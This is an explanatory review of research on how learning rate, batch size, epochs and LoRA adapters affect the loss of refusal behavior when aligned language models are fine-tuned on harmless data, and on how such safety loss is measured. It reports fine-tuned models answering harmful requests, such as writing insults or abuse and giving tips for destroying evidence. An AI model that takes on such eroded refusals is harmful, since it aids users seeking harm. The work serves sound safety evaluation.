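# How learning rate, epochs and adapter choice affect the loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning

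## What do fine-tuning settings control, and what does it mean to lose safety?

In the first and longest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text. After this stage, it will continue almost anything a user types, even if the continuation is unhelpful or harmful. Developers then train it further to produce an aligned model, meaning one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from 2023, are aligned models.

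Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of data, usually to make it better at one job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, imagine a developer who turns an aligned model into a tutor for high-school students. This is benign fine-tuning, because the training data contain nothing harmful. The developer expects the model to keep its refusals, but it often loses some of them. The safety loss is the increase in harmful answers after fine-tuning, measured by running the same test prompts before and after. Screening the data for toxic text does not help in benign fine-tuning, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, because harmless examples contain nothing for a filter to remove.

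The tutor's developer also has to choose a few numerical settings before training starts. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), developers typically choose the values that perform best on held-out examples of the task. That choice doesn't take safety into account, though the settings may affect safety a good deal.

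### What happens during training

A fine-tuning dataset is a list of prompts, each with the answer the developer would like to see. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Write x for a prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the desired answer, and θ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The loss on one example is

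loss(x, y; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

and supervised fine-tuning looks for weights that make the sum of these losses over the whole dataset as small as possible. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss. One to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the training pulls hardest where the model's own habits differ most from the data.

The formula has no term for harmful requests. If the dataset contains only arithmetic or tutoring examples, the model's refusals can weaken while the loss keeps falling, and a developer who watches only the loss curve will not notice the change.

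Training lowers the loss in many small moves. The software takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient g (the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and shifts the weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

One such change is an update step, and the learning rate, η, scales it. Most people use an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. A typical step therefore moves a weight by about η, whatever the raw size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the official recommendation for Llama-2, each move is tiny, but there can be many of them.

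The effective batch size is the number of examples used to compute each weight update. It can be larger than what fits in a graphics card's memory because the software can process several small batches in turn and add up their gradients before changing the weights, which is called gradient accumulation. For example, eight batches of 16 give an effective batch size of 128. A larger batch averages over more examples, so each update depends less on which examples were sampled.

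An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The number of steps then follows:

steps = examples × epochs / effective batch size

Dolly, for example, is a collection of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Qi and colleagues used a version with 14,624 examples. One epoch takes about 114 steps at a batch size of 128 and 914 steps at a batch size of 16, but each step with the smaller batch uses a noisier estimate of the gradient.

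Because these settings interact, a single one means little when a paper reports it alone. A study that shrinks the batch and keeps the epochs fixed also increases the number of updates, so any change in safety could come from noisier gradients or from the extra updates. A low learning rate over many steps may also move the weights as far as a high one over few.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

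Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. For a model with seven billion weights, this takes a lot of memory, and the developer has to store another complete copy of the model for each new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids both problems by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added parameters, typically fewer than 1% of the total, according to Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

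The best-known PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves a chosen matrix W alone and adds a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer sets the rank r far below d and k, and the constant α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at the first step and the model behaves as the original did. After training, the developer can permanently add the correction into W, and the model then runs no slower than before.

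Full fine-tuning can change all of the about 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. LoRA at rank 16 trains only 131,072 entries (4,096 × 16 in B and 16 × 4,096 in A), or one for every 128 in the original. The share of the whole model that LoRA trains depends on which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues added adapters only to the attention layers, where the model relates the tokens of a text to one another.

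LoRA trains few parameters, but that doesn't by itself mean it preserves more of the model's existing behavior. A rank-16 correction can alter its layer's output along at most 16 independent directions, where a full update could use up to 4,096, but the rank doesn't limit how large the change is. A high learning rate or a large α can make the correction as large as one likes, and Hu and colleagues note that with the usual optimizer, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. They wanted to save memory and storage, and they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on task performance. Only safety tests can show whether LoRA preserves refusals.

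### Counting harmful answers

A safety test is a list of harmful requests, plus some way to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The judge that does the labelling may be a list of keywords, a small classifier or another language model. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write the resulting attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = (1/K) · Σᵢ S(f(hᵢ))

where h₁ to h_K are the harmful prompts, f(hᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, and S is 1 if the judge calls that answer unsafe and 0 if not. The safety loss is then the ASR after fine-tuning minus the ASR before.

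The term "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from research on attacks against language models. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard framework for testing these attacks, defines ASR as the share of an attacker's test prompts that elicit the harmful behavior from a given model, and uses it to compare attacks. Studies of benign fine-tuning use the same term, although they have no attacker and keep the prompts fixed while the model changes.

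Studies differ in what they count as "unsafe". Kim and colleagues use two versions of S. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase from a fixed list of refusals, and as a successful attack otherwise. The second asks GPT-4 to grade the answer from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as unsafe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) surveys 76 studies that test models with adversarial prompts. Of these, 23 took their definition from earlier work, 18 relied on an existing model to decide, and 12 used ratings of harm, with some combining approaches. Two papers that report the same ASR of 16% may therefore describe quite different behavior, even if their judges make no errors.

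The harmfulness rate, a closely related measure, is generally the share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a judge. Qi and colleagues define it strictly, and the evidence on harmless data starts with their study.

### The first result on harmless data

Their paper came out in October 2023. They tested models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of forbidden use drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The categories range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 judged each answer using the policy, the request and a scoring guide, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. A 1 means the model declined or steered the conversation somewhere acceptable. A 5 means it did what the user asked with no regard for the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 requests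 whose answers score a 5.

Four of the researchers graded 400 answers themselves to check GPT-4's grades. On the full five-point scale, their agreement with GPT-4 was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with a cut at 3. These results are reassuring about GPT-4's ability to separate harmful from harmless answers, but somewhat less so about its ability to separate a 4 from a 5, which the harmfulness rate depends on.

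The study used two training datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, the second of which has about 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. It fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch at the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which at the time let customers choose only the number of epochs. It also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.

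| Model | Training data (one epoch) | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates for one model differ slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), which was used both before and after training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca increased Llama-2's fully harmful answers from 1 to 53 out of 330.

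These are large effects from ordinary data, but the models were still far from answering every harmful request. When the same researchers trained on small sets of deliberately harmful examples, the rates reached 80% or more. The size of the effect from benign data also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, with keyword matching as the judge, Alpaca training raised the rate from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2 and from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rates rose in both tests, but the rise for Llama-2 was a third as large on AdvBench.

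Two features of the study's design probably raise the harmfulness rates or make them sound worse than they are. First, the researchers removed every example that looked related to safety before training, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. Someone using the original files would also train on a few refusals. Second, the harmfulness rate counts working malware the same as a campaign leaflet, because, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores how serious a harm would be. Both models lost safety behavior most consistently on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

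The finding also holds for more recent models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of benign training can undo most of the alignment in some newer small models, including Gemma-3-1B and the Llama-3.2 family.

### Data or settings?

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may lose its safety behavior because it forgets its alignment as it learns something new, or because training for pure helpfulness works against harmlessness. They also noticed that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra epochs did not necessarily do so. It is therefore unclear whether a developer should blame the dataset or how it was used in training.

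Kim and colleagues attribute most of the safety loss to optimization settings. With Llama models and Dolly, they reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and epochs. They conclude that poor optimization choices often cause the safety loss that others had considered inherent to fine-tuning. But another result in the same paper points to the training data instead. Training on ORCA, another general instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca.

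Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this more directly. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on those answers using the usual training procedure. The model was much less harmful than when trained on the original answers, though after enough epochs on the Dolly questions it was still slightly more harmful than before fine-tuning. They attribute the loss of safety mainly to the content or format of the data.

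These results can all be true, because the data determine the direction of each gradient and the settings determine how far the weights move in response. Aggressive settings may do little damage when the model would have given the training answers anyway, since the gradients are then small, but they may do a lot when the answers conflict with its earlier training. A developer who fine-tunes in good faith can seldom switch to a safer dataset, because the data are the reason for training. For that developer, the practical question is how much of the safety loss careful settings can prevent.

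## How reliable are measurements of safety after fine-tuning?

Researchers test how much careful settings help by fine-tuning the same model on the same data under two settings and comparing the harmfulness rates. The rates may differ by only a few percentage points, and the judge, the test prompts or chance can also produce a gap of that size. A group at the National Research Council of Canada measured these effects in two studies, one by Fraser and colleagues in June 2025 and one by Vishnubhotla and colleagues a year later.

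### Four models, four sets of prompts, two judges

The later study is broader. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of four open models: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B. They used five harmless datasets, a cleaned part of Alpaca and four with answers that a program can check: GSM8K (school mathematics problems with worked solutions), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

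For each model and dataset, the study trained LoRA adapters in four configurations, with rank 16 or 64, placed on either two of the attention matrices or all the linear layers. Each of the 80 training runs lasted five epochs, and the model was saved and tested after every epoch, giving 400 saved models. The learning rate was always 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the results don't show the effect of a lower one. The effective batch size was 16, but some runs used 8 or 4 to fit the graphics card's memory and therefore took two or four times as many update steps.

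The safety tests used 1,840 harmful prompts. BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and answers, supplied 700 from its evaluation set and another 500 that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful in intent. A further 440 came from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which has ten prompts for each of 44 kinds of risk. The last 200 were the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much.

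Two judge models labelled the answers. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The other judge, which comes with SORRY-Bench, checks whether an answer gives real help with the request. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it from a small Mistral model on 2,640 answers that people had labelled, and it agreed closely with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

The study also measured accuracy on held-out examples of the task and the perplexity of the answers, both of which safety papers often leave out. Perplexity is a rough check on whether the answers were coherent. It is the exponential of a second language model's average loss per token on the answer, in this case the much older GPT-2. Fluent English has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

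### When the model answers with a single letter

Every training answer in ARC is one letter. A model lowers its loss fastest by learning to produce a letter and stop, and after enough training it does this even for prompts unrelated to ARC. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave such models the safety prompts, many replies were a single character. BoolQ had a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a killing.

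Llama Guard labelled that reply unsafe, along with many of the single-letter replies, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. Such errors can make the harmfulness rate alarmingly high. For the ARC-trained models with the best task accuracy, the rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-3-8B. After training on GSM8K, the same two models scored 8.5% and 7.0%. The ARC models' higher rates largely reflect a lost ability to answer in sentences, and don't show that training on school science questions is far more dangerous than training on school mathematics.

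It isn't obvious how to score a reply to a harmful prompt when the reply is only a single letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think "safe" is the better label, since a single letter gives no help with a crime. SORRY-Bench's definition also supports that label, because it counts any answer without real help as a refusal. Keyword matching would count the same letter as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal phrase. None of these labels shows whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For narrow tasks, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful multiple-choice questions. They also recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score.

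### Refusing and being harmless

Alpaca's answers are ordinary text, so incoherence was less of a problem for models trained on them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used these models to compare the two judges. The share of answers that complied with the request was generally higher than the share that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A model can comply with a harmful request and still produce something harmless. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models than for smaller ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, they often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, its harmfulness fell while its compliance rose, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether further training made it safer.

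For example, Fraser and colleagues asked two models fine-tuned on Dolly for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The Llama model produced a vague complaint about the economy, and the Mistral model produced a list of crude insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as fulfilling the request. Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, gave the Llama answer 0.04 and the Mistral answer 0.90.

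Labeling a response safe also doesn't establish that it is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how well various tools detect refusals, using the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals a tool finds with the share of its refusal labels that are correct. On harmful prompts, counting every response that Llama Guard 2 labeled safe as a refusal gave an F1 of 85.0 out of 100. Adding harmless prompts lowered the score to 64.1, because a safe response to a harmless prompt usually answers it rather than refusing.

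Keyword matching scored 70.2 on the harmful prompts, against 95.4 for GPT-4. It wrongly counts a reply as safe when the model opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B responded to the request about destroying evidence by declining in its first sentence and then offering tips. Keyword matching also wrongly counts a useless or confused reply as unsafe when it contains no apology.

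Automated labelling can often mistake real answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a mix of phrase matching and a small judge model had labelled as refusals, and by majority vote they found that 136 (27%) contained a real answer. The questions were about culture, so the rate for harmful requests may differ. *SCANS* (2024), however, reports that string matching came close to human judgments for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna, two older models that tend to refuse in stock phrases.

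Fine-tuning makes keyword lists less reliable for detecting refusals because it changes how a model writes, often on purpose. A list that fits the original model may miss refusals from the fine-tuned one, so part of the measured safety loss could be only a change in wording. Language-model judges are also sensitive to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two answers by up to 98%. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of harmful answers raised the share that safety judges missed by as much as 0.24.

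These errors do not cancel out even when the models being compared are closely related. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on more than five million answers to adversarial prompts. The gap between the two judges varied by up to 24% from model to model, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. They also reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated o1 as significantly safer (p ≈ 0.004), but the difference was not significant when humans graded the same benchmark (p ≈ 0.38).

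### Which harmful prompts?

Even with a single judge, the choice of prompts can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and used Llama Guard to judge its responses to prompts from four sources, analyzing each source separately. The final model was much less harmful than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more harmful on the 500 BeaverTails prompts with clearly harmful intent. Two papers could therefore accurately report opposite effects of the same mathematics training on safety.

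The direction of change during training was fairly consistent across the four prompt sources. The comparison with the original model, which defines safety loss, was less consistent. Pooling the prompts doesn't resolve this, because the pooled rate depends on each source's share of the prompts. BeaverTails supplied 1,200 of the 1,840 prompts (65%), so the pooled rates in this study mostly reflect BeaverTails.

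Safety benchmarks differ in how much they cover each topic. SORRY-Bench gives equal weight to all its categories, including unqualified legal advice and political persuasion, which many developers would allow. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier datasets had many prompts about topics such as fraud and sexual content and far fewer about self-harm. If fine-tuning weakens refusals for some topics more than others, as Qi and colleagues found, a benchmark's average score depends on how many prompts it has for each topic. A broader audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found that measurement choices also affected results for models that had not been fine-tuned for the study. Its results on excessive refusal changed little with a different judge, but those on harmful compliance were much less stable, mostly because judges disagreed about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect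 help.

### The same training, run again

A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter, and developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. Fraser and colleagues tested how much the choice of seed changes a model's measured safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, using LoRA with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. Including the models trained on self-written answers, this produced 150 saved models, which they tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts with the benchmark's own judge.

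Fine-tuning on the original Dolly and Alpaca answers raised harmfulness substantially in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 73% and another gave 82%, a difference of about 40 prompts out of 440. A researcher who trained only one model at each of two learning rates could therefore mistake a nine-point difference between seeds for an effect of the learning rate.

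Randomness in how a model generates its answers can also affect safety scores. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Fraser and colleagues tested temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. They also ran the benchmark five times on the same model at 0.7, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another.

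Testing only at temperature 0 makes the results repeatable, but it hides variation between sampled answers that users will still encounter. Beyer and colleagues point to work in which models that looked robust at temperature 0 still gave harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling. It is better to sample several answers to each prompt and average their scores.

Results from commercial fine-tuning services are weak evidence of the effect of training settings, because nobody outside the provider knows what else changed. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same kinds of data, its harmfulness score fell, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise in 2023. The service's logs recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that other safeguards operate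 during or after training. But when the fine-tuned model complied with requests for hateful text, its output was sometimes more toxic than anything they saw from the original.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5% afterwards. That is two and a half times as many harmful answers, a large change for a developer, but a benchmark with few prompts can easily miss it.

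Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference. If each answer is either safe or unsafe, and the two models get separate, independently chosen prompts, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, so a study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The bracketed term is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0671, and the denominator is 0.03² = 0.0009. The study therefore needs about 585 prompts per model.

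Many benchmarks are smaller than that. The table uses the same formula to show the smallest rise from 2% that each one could detect with 80% power. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench are two other public sets of harmful prompts. The formula is only a rough guide for the smallest set.

| Test set | Prompts | Smallest detectable rise from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | to about 12% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | to about 6.5% |
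| HarmBench | 400 | to about 5.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | to about 5.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | to about 5.2% |
| Pooled set of Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 | to about 3.5% |

Studies of fine-tuning normally give both models the same prompts, which allows a paired analysis that needs fewer prompts. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and both models tend to fail on the harder ones. A paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by measuring the change on each prompt. In the formula, this means subtracting twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the bracket. With a correlation of 0.5, the bracket shrinks from 0.0671 to 0.0366 and the requirement falls to about 320 prompts. In the best case, where every prompt that failed before fine-tuning also fails afterwards, it falls to about 254. These smaller numbers apply only if the researchers keep the result for each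 prompt and analyze the pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes this kind of calculation, with a setting for how strongly the two models' results are correlated.

The formula assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain near-copies of the same request, which increases the number of prompts needed. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading-comprehension test about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

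The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain large differences. The drop of about 11 points that Kim and colleagues achieved would be more than four standard errors even with 300 separate prompts for each model. Differences of two or three points between neighboring settings could be due to the choice of prompts. Adding prompts doesn't remove the effect of the seed, because a larger benchmark only measures the same one or two trained models more precisely.

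### Comparing two settings fairly

Two fine-tuning settings have to reach about the same task performance before anyone compares their safety, because a learning rate close to zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do this by choosing the saved model with the best task accuracy, as a developer would, and they apply the same rule when they evaluate a method for protecting safety. However, their shaded error bands show variation across LoRA configurations, not across seeds. Fraser and colleagues run multiple seeds but do not measure task performance.

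Each setting needs several training runs, and the study should report the spread as well as the average. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more compute and suggest that five runs of one model may be more useful than single runs of five models. A study that tests many settings and reports the safest one needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance.

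Someone needs to read the model's answers before trusting any safety score. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand whenever a new method may have changed how a model writes. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a problem such as half the answers being single letters. Running two judges that measure different things on the same answers then shows whether refusal, harmful content or both changed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this by reporting an unsafe rate from Llama Guard and a refusal rate from WildGuard.

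Equal task performance is the hardest of these conditions to meet with Alpaca, the dataset researchers have used most. Alpaca has no standard accuracy score, so a study that uses only Alpaca can't easily show that the model learned as much under the gentler setting as under the harsher one.

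## How do learning rate and batch size change the loss of safety?

Qi and colleagues also used Alpaca to compare training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on it with every combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes. Each of the eight runs trained all the model's weights for one epoch, or about 50,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the model gave fully harmful answers to 0.3% of the 330 test requests. The table shows this harmfulness rate after each run.

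| Batch size | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Learning rate made a larger difference than batch size. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. The least harmful run at the higher learning rate (31.5%) was worse than the most harmful run at the lower one (23.6%).

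Smaller batches went with more harm. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the rate of harmful answers by 7.6 points at the lower learning rate and by 12.1 points at the higher one. Nearly all of the increase came from cutting the batch size below 64. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the runs with batch sizes of 64 and 128 differed by one harmful answer out of 330.

Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. With 330 requests, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about three to four points, ignoring the gain in precision from using the same requests each time. The gaps between learning rates are 16 to 23 points, all in the same direction, so they are hard to attribute to the choice of requests or the random seed. The batch-size effect is less certain, because Fraser and colleagues saw differences of up to nine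 points between seeds, though with a smaller model. The main reason to believe in it is that it appeared at both learning rates.

None of the eight runs kept the harmfulness rate anywhere near 0.3%, not even the one at the officially recommended settings (a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128).

### Smaller batches also mean more steps

All eight runs lasted one epoch, so smaller batches meant both more update steps and noisier gradients. With 50,000 examples, a batch size of 128 takes about 391 steps. A batch size of 16 takes 3,125, eight times as many, and its gradients are about 2.8 times as noisy (√8). The table doesn't show how much each of these two differences contributed to the results.

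AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate η in one step. Over a whole run, a weight can therefore move at most about η × steps, and only if every step moves it in the same direction. This limit gives a rough way to compare how far the weights could move in each run.

If the steps instead pointed in random directions, most of them would cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point would be about η × √steps. The next table lists both distances for each run, sorted by maximum distance.

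| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Maximum distance (η × steps) | Distance with random steps (η × √steps) | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 391 | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 16.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 781 | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 15.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 391 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 34.2% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 1,563 | 0.031 | 0.0008 | 20.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 781 | 0.039 | 0.0014 | 31.5% |
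| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 3,125 | 0.063 | 0.0011 | 23.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 1,563 | 0.078 | 0.0020 | 37.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 3,125 | 0.156 | 0.0028 | 46.4% |

Harmfulness doesn't rise steadily with the maximum distance the weights could travel, so the size of each step seems to matter beyond the total distance. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16, the weights could travel up to 0.063, more than three times the 0.020 possible at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 128. Yet the run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ was more harmful, at 34.2% against 23.6%. Two other pairs in the table show the same reversal.

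By the random-step figures, the two runs end up almost equally far from the original model (0.0011 and 0.0010), and the harmfulness rates come much closer to rising with distance. This suggests a simpler reading, in which large steps may be harmful mainly because many small ones cancel out and leave the weights nearer to where they began. Real training lies between fully random and fully consistent steps, since part of each gradient is consistent from batch to batch and part is noise. Deciding between the readings would require measuring weight drift in each of the eight models. Kim and colleagues measured it in their own fine-tuned models and found that the attack success rate tended to rise with drift.

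These calculations assume a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues report the optimizer, learning rate and batch size for their Alpaca runs, but not a learning rate schedule. The assumption probably matters little for the comparison, because a schedule that shrinks the learning rate in the same proportions in every run would reduce all eight distances by about the same factor without changing their order.

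### Giving the slower runs more time

A low learning rate may preserve refusals only because the model has learned less of everything. Kim and colleagues (August 2025) designed their comparison with this possibility in mind. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs to compensate.

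They measured safety on AdvBench and usefulness on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions where another model, here GPT-4o, grades the answers from 1 to 10. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation were associated with lower attack success rates, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. Together, the best settings accounted for the 11-point drop on Dolly.

Gradient accumulation only raises the effective batch size, so this part of the study mostly repeats the batch-size comparison. It does suggest that developers with little GPU memory can get the same benefit if they accept slower training.

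The extra epochs strengthen the learning-rate result. A run with a low learning rate takes more steps when it trains for longer, so if it still ends up safer, fewer steps can't be the reason. The extra epochs help less with batch size, because Kim and colleagues added them to make up for slower learning, not to equalize the number of steps. Isolating the effect of noise would require equal steps, so a run with a batch size of 64 would need four times as many epochs as a run with a batch size of 16.

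Their learning-rate schedule also limits how far the extra epochs can move the weights, because it multiplies the learning rate by 0.85 at intervals. If the interval is one epoch, as is common with this kind of schedule, the tenth epoch runs at 23% of the initial rate, and all ten epochs can move the weights only as far as 5.4 epochs at the initial rate.

Kim and colleagues describe their default settings as those of Qi and colleagues, but they trained with an effective batch size of 16 (8 examples on each of two graphics cards), while the default in the earlier study was 128. This is a weakness, because their "standard" fine-tuning matches the most harmful batch size in the Alpaca table, which leaves more room for improvement.

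Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and tested it on AdvBench with keyword matching. Qi and colleagues found an attack success rate of 5.2% with a batch size of 128, while Kim and colleagues found 18.46% with a batch size of 16. The gap is consistent with smaller batches causing a greater loss of safety, but the number of epochs, the system prompts and the keyword lists may also have differed.

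MT-Bench is a poor check on whether the slower runs learned their task, because it measures general ability, which fine-tuning on these datasets tends to reduce. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after one epoch of Alpaca. A model that had barely changed would keep both its refusals and its high score, so it would look like an ideal result. The loss on held-out Dolly examples would show more directly whether the model had learned the task.

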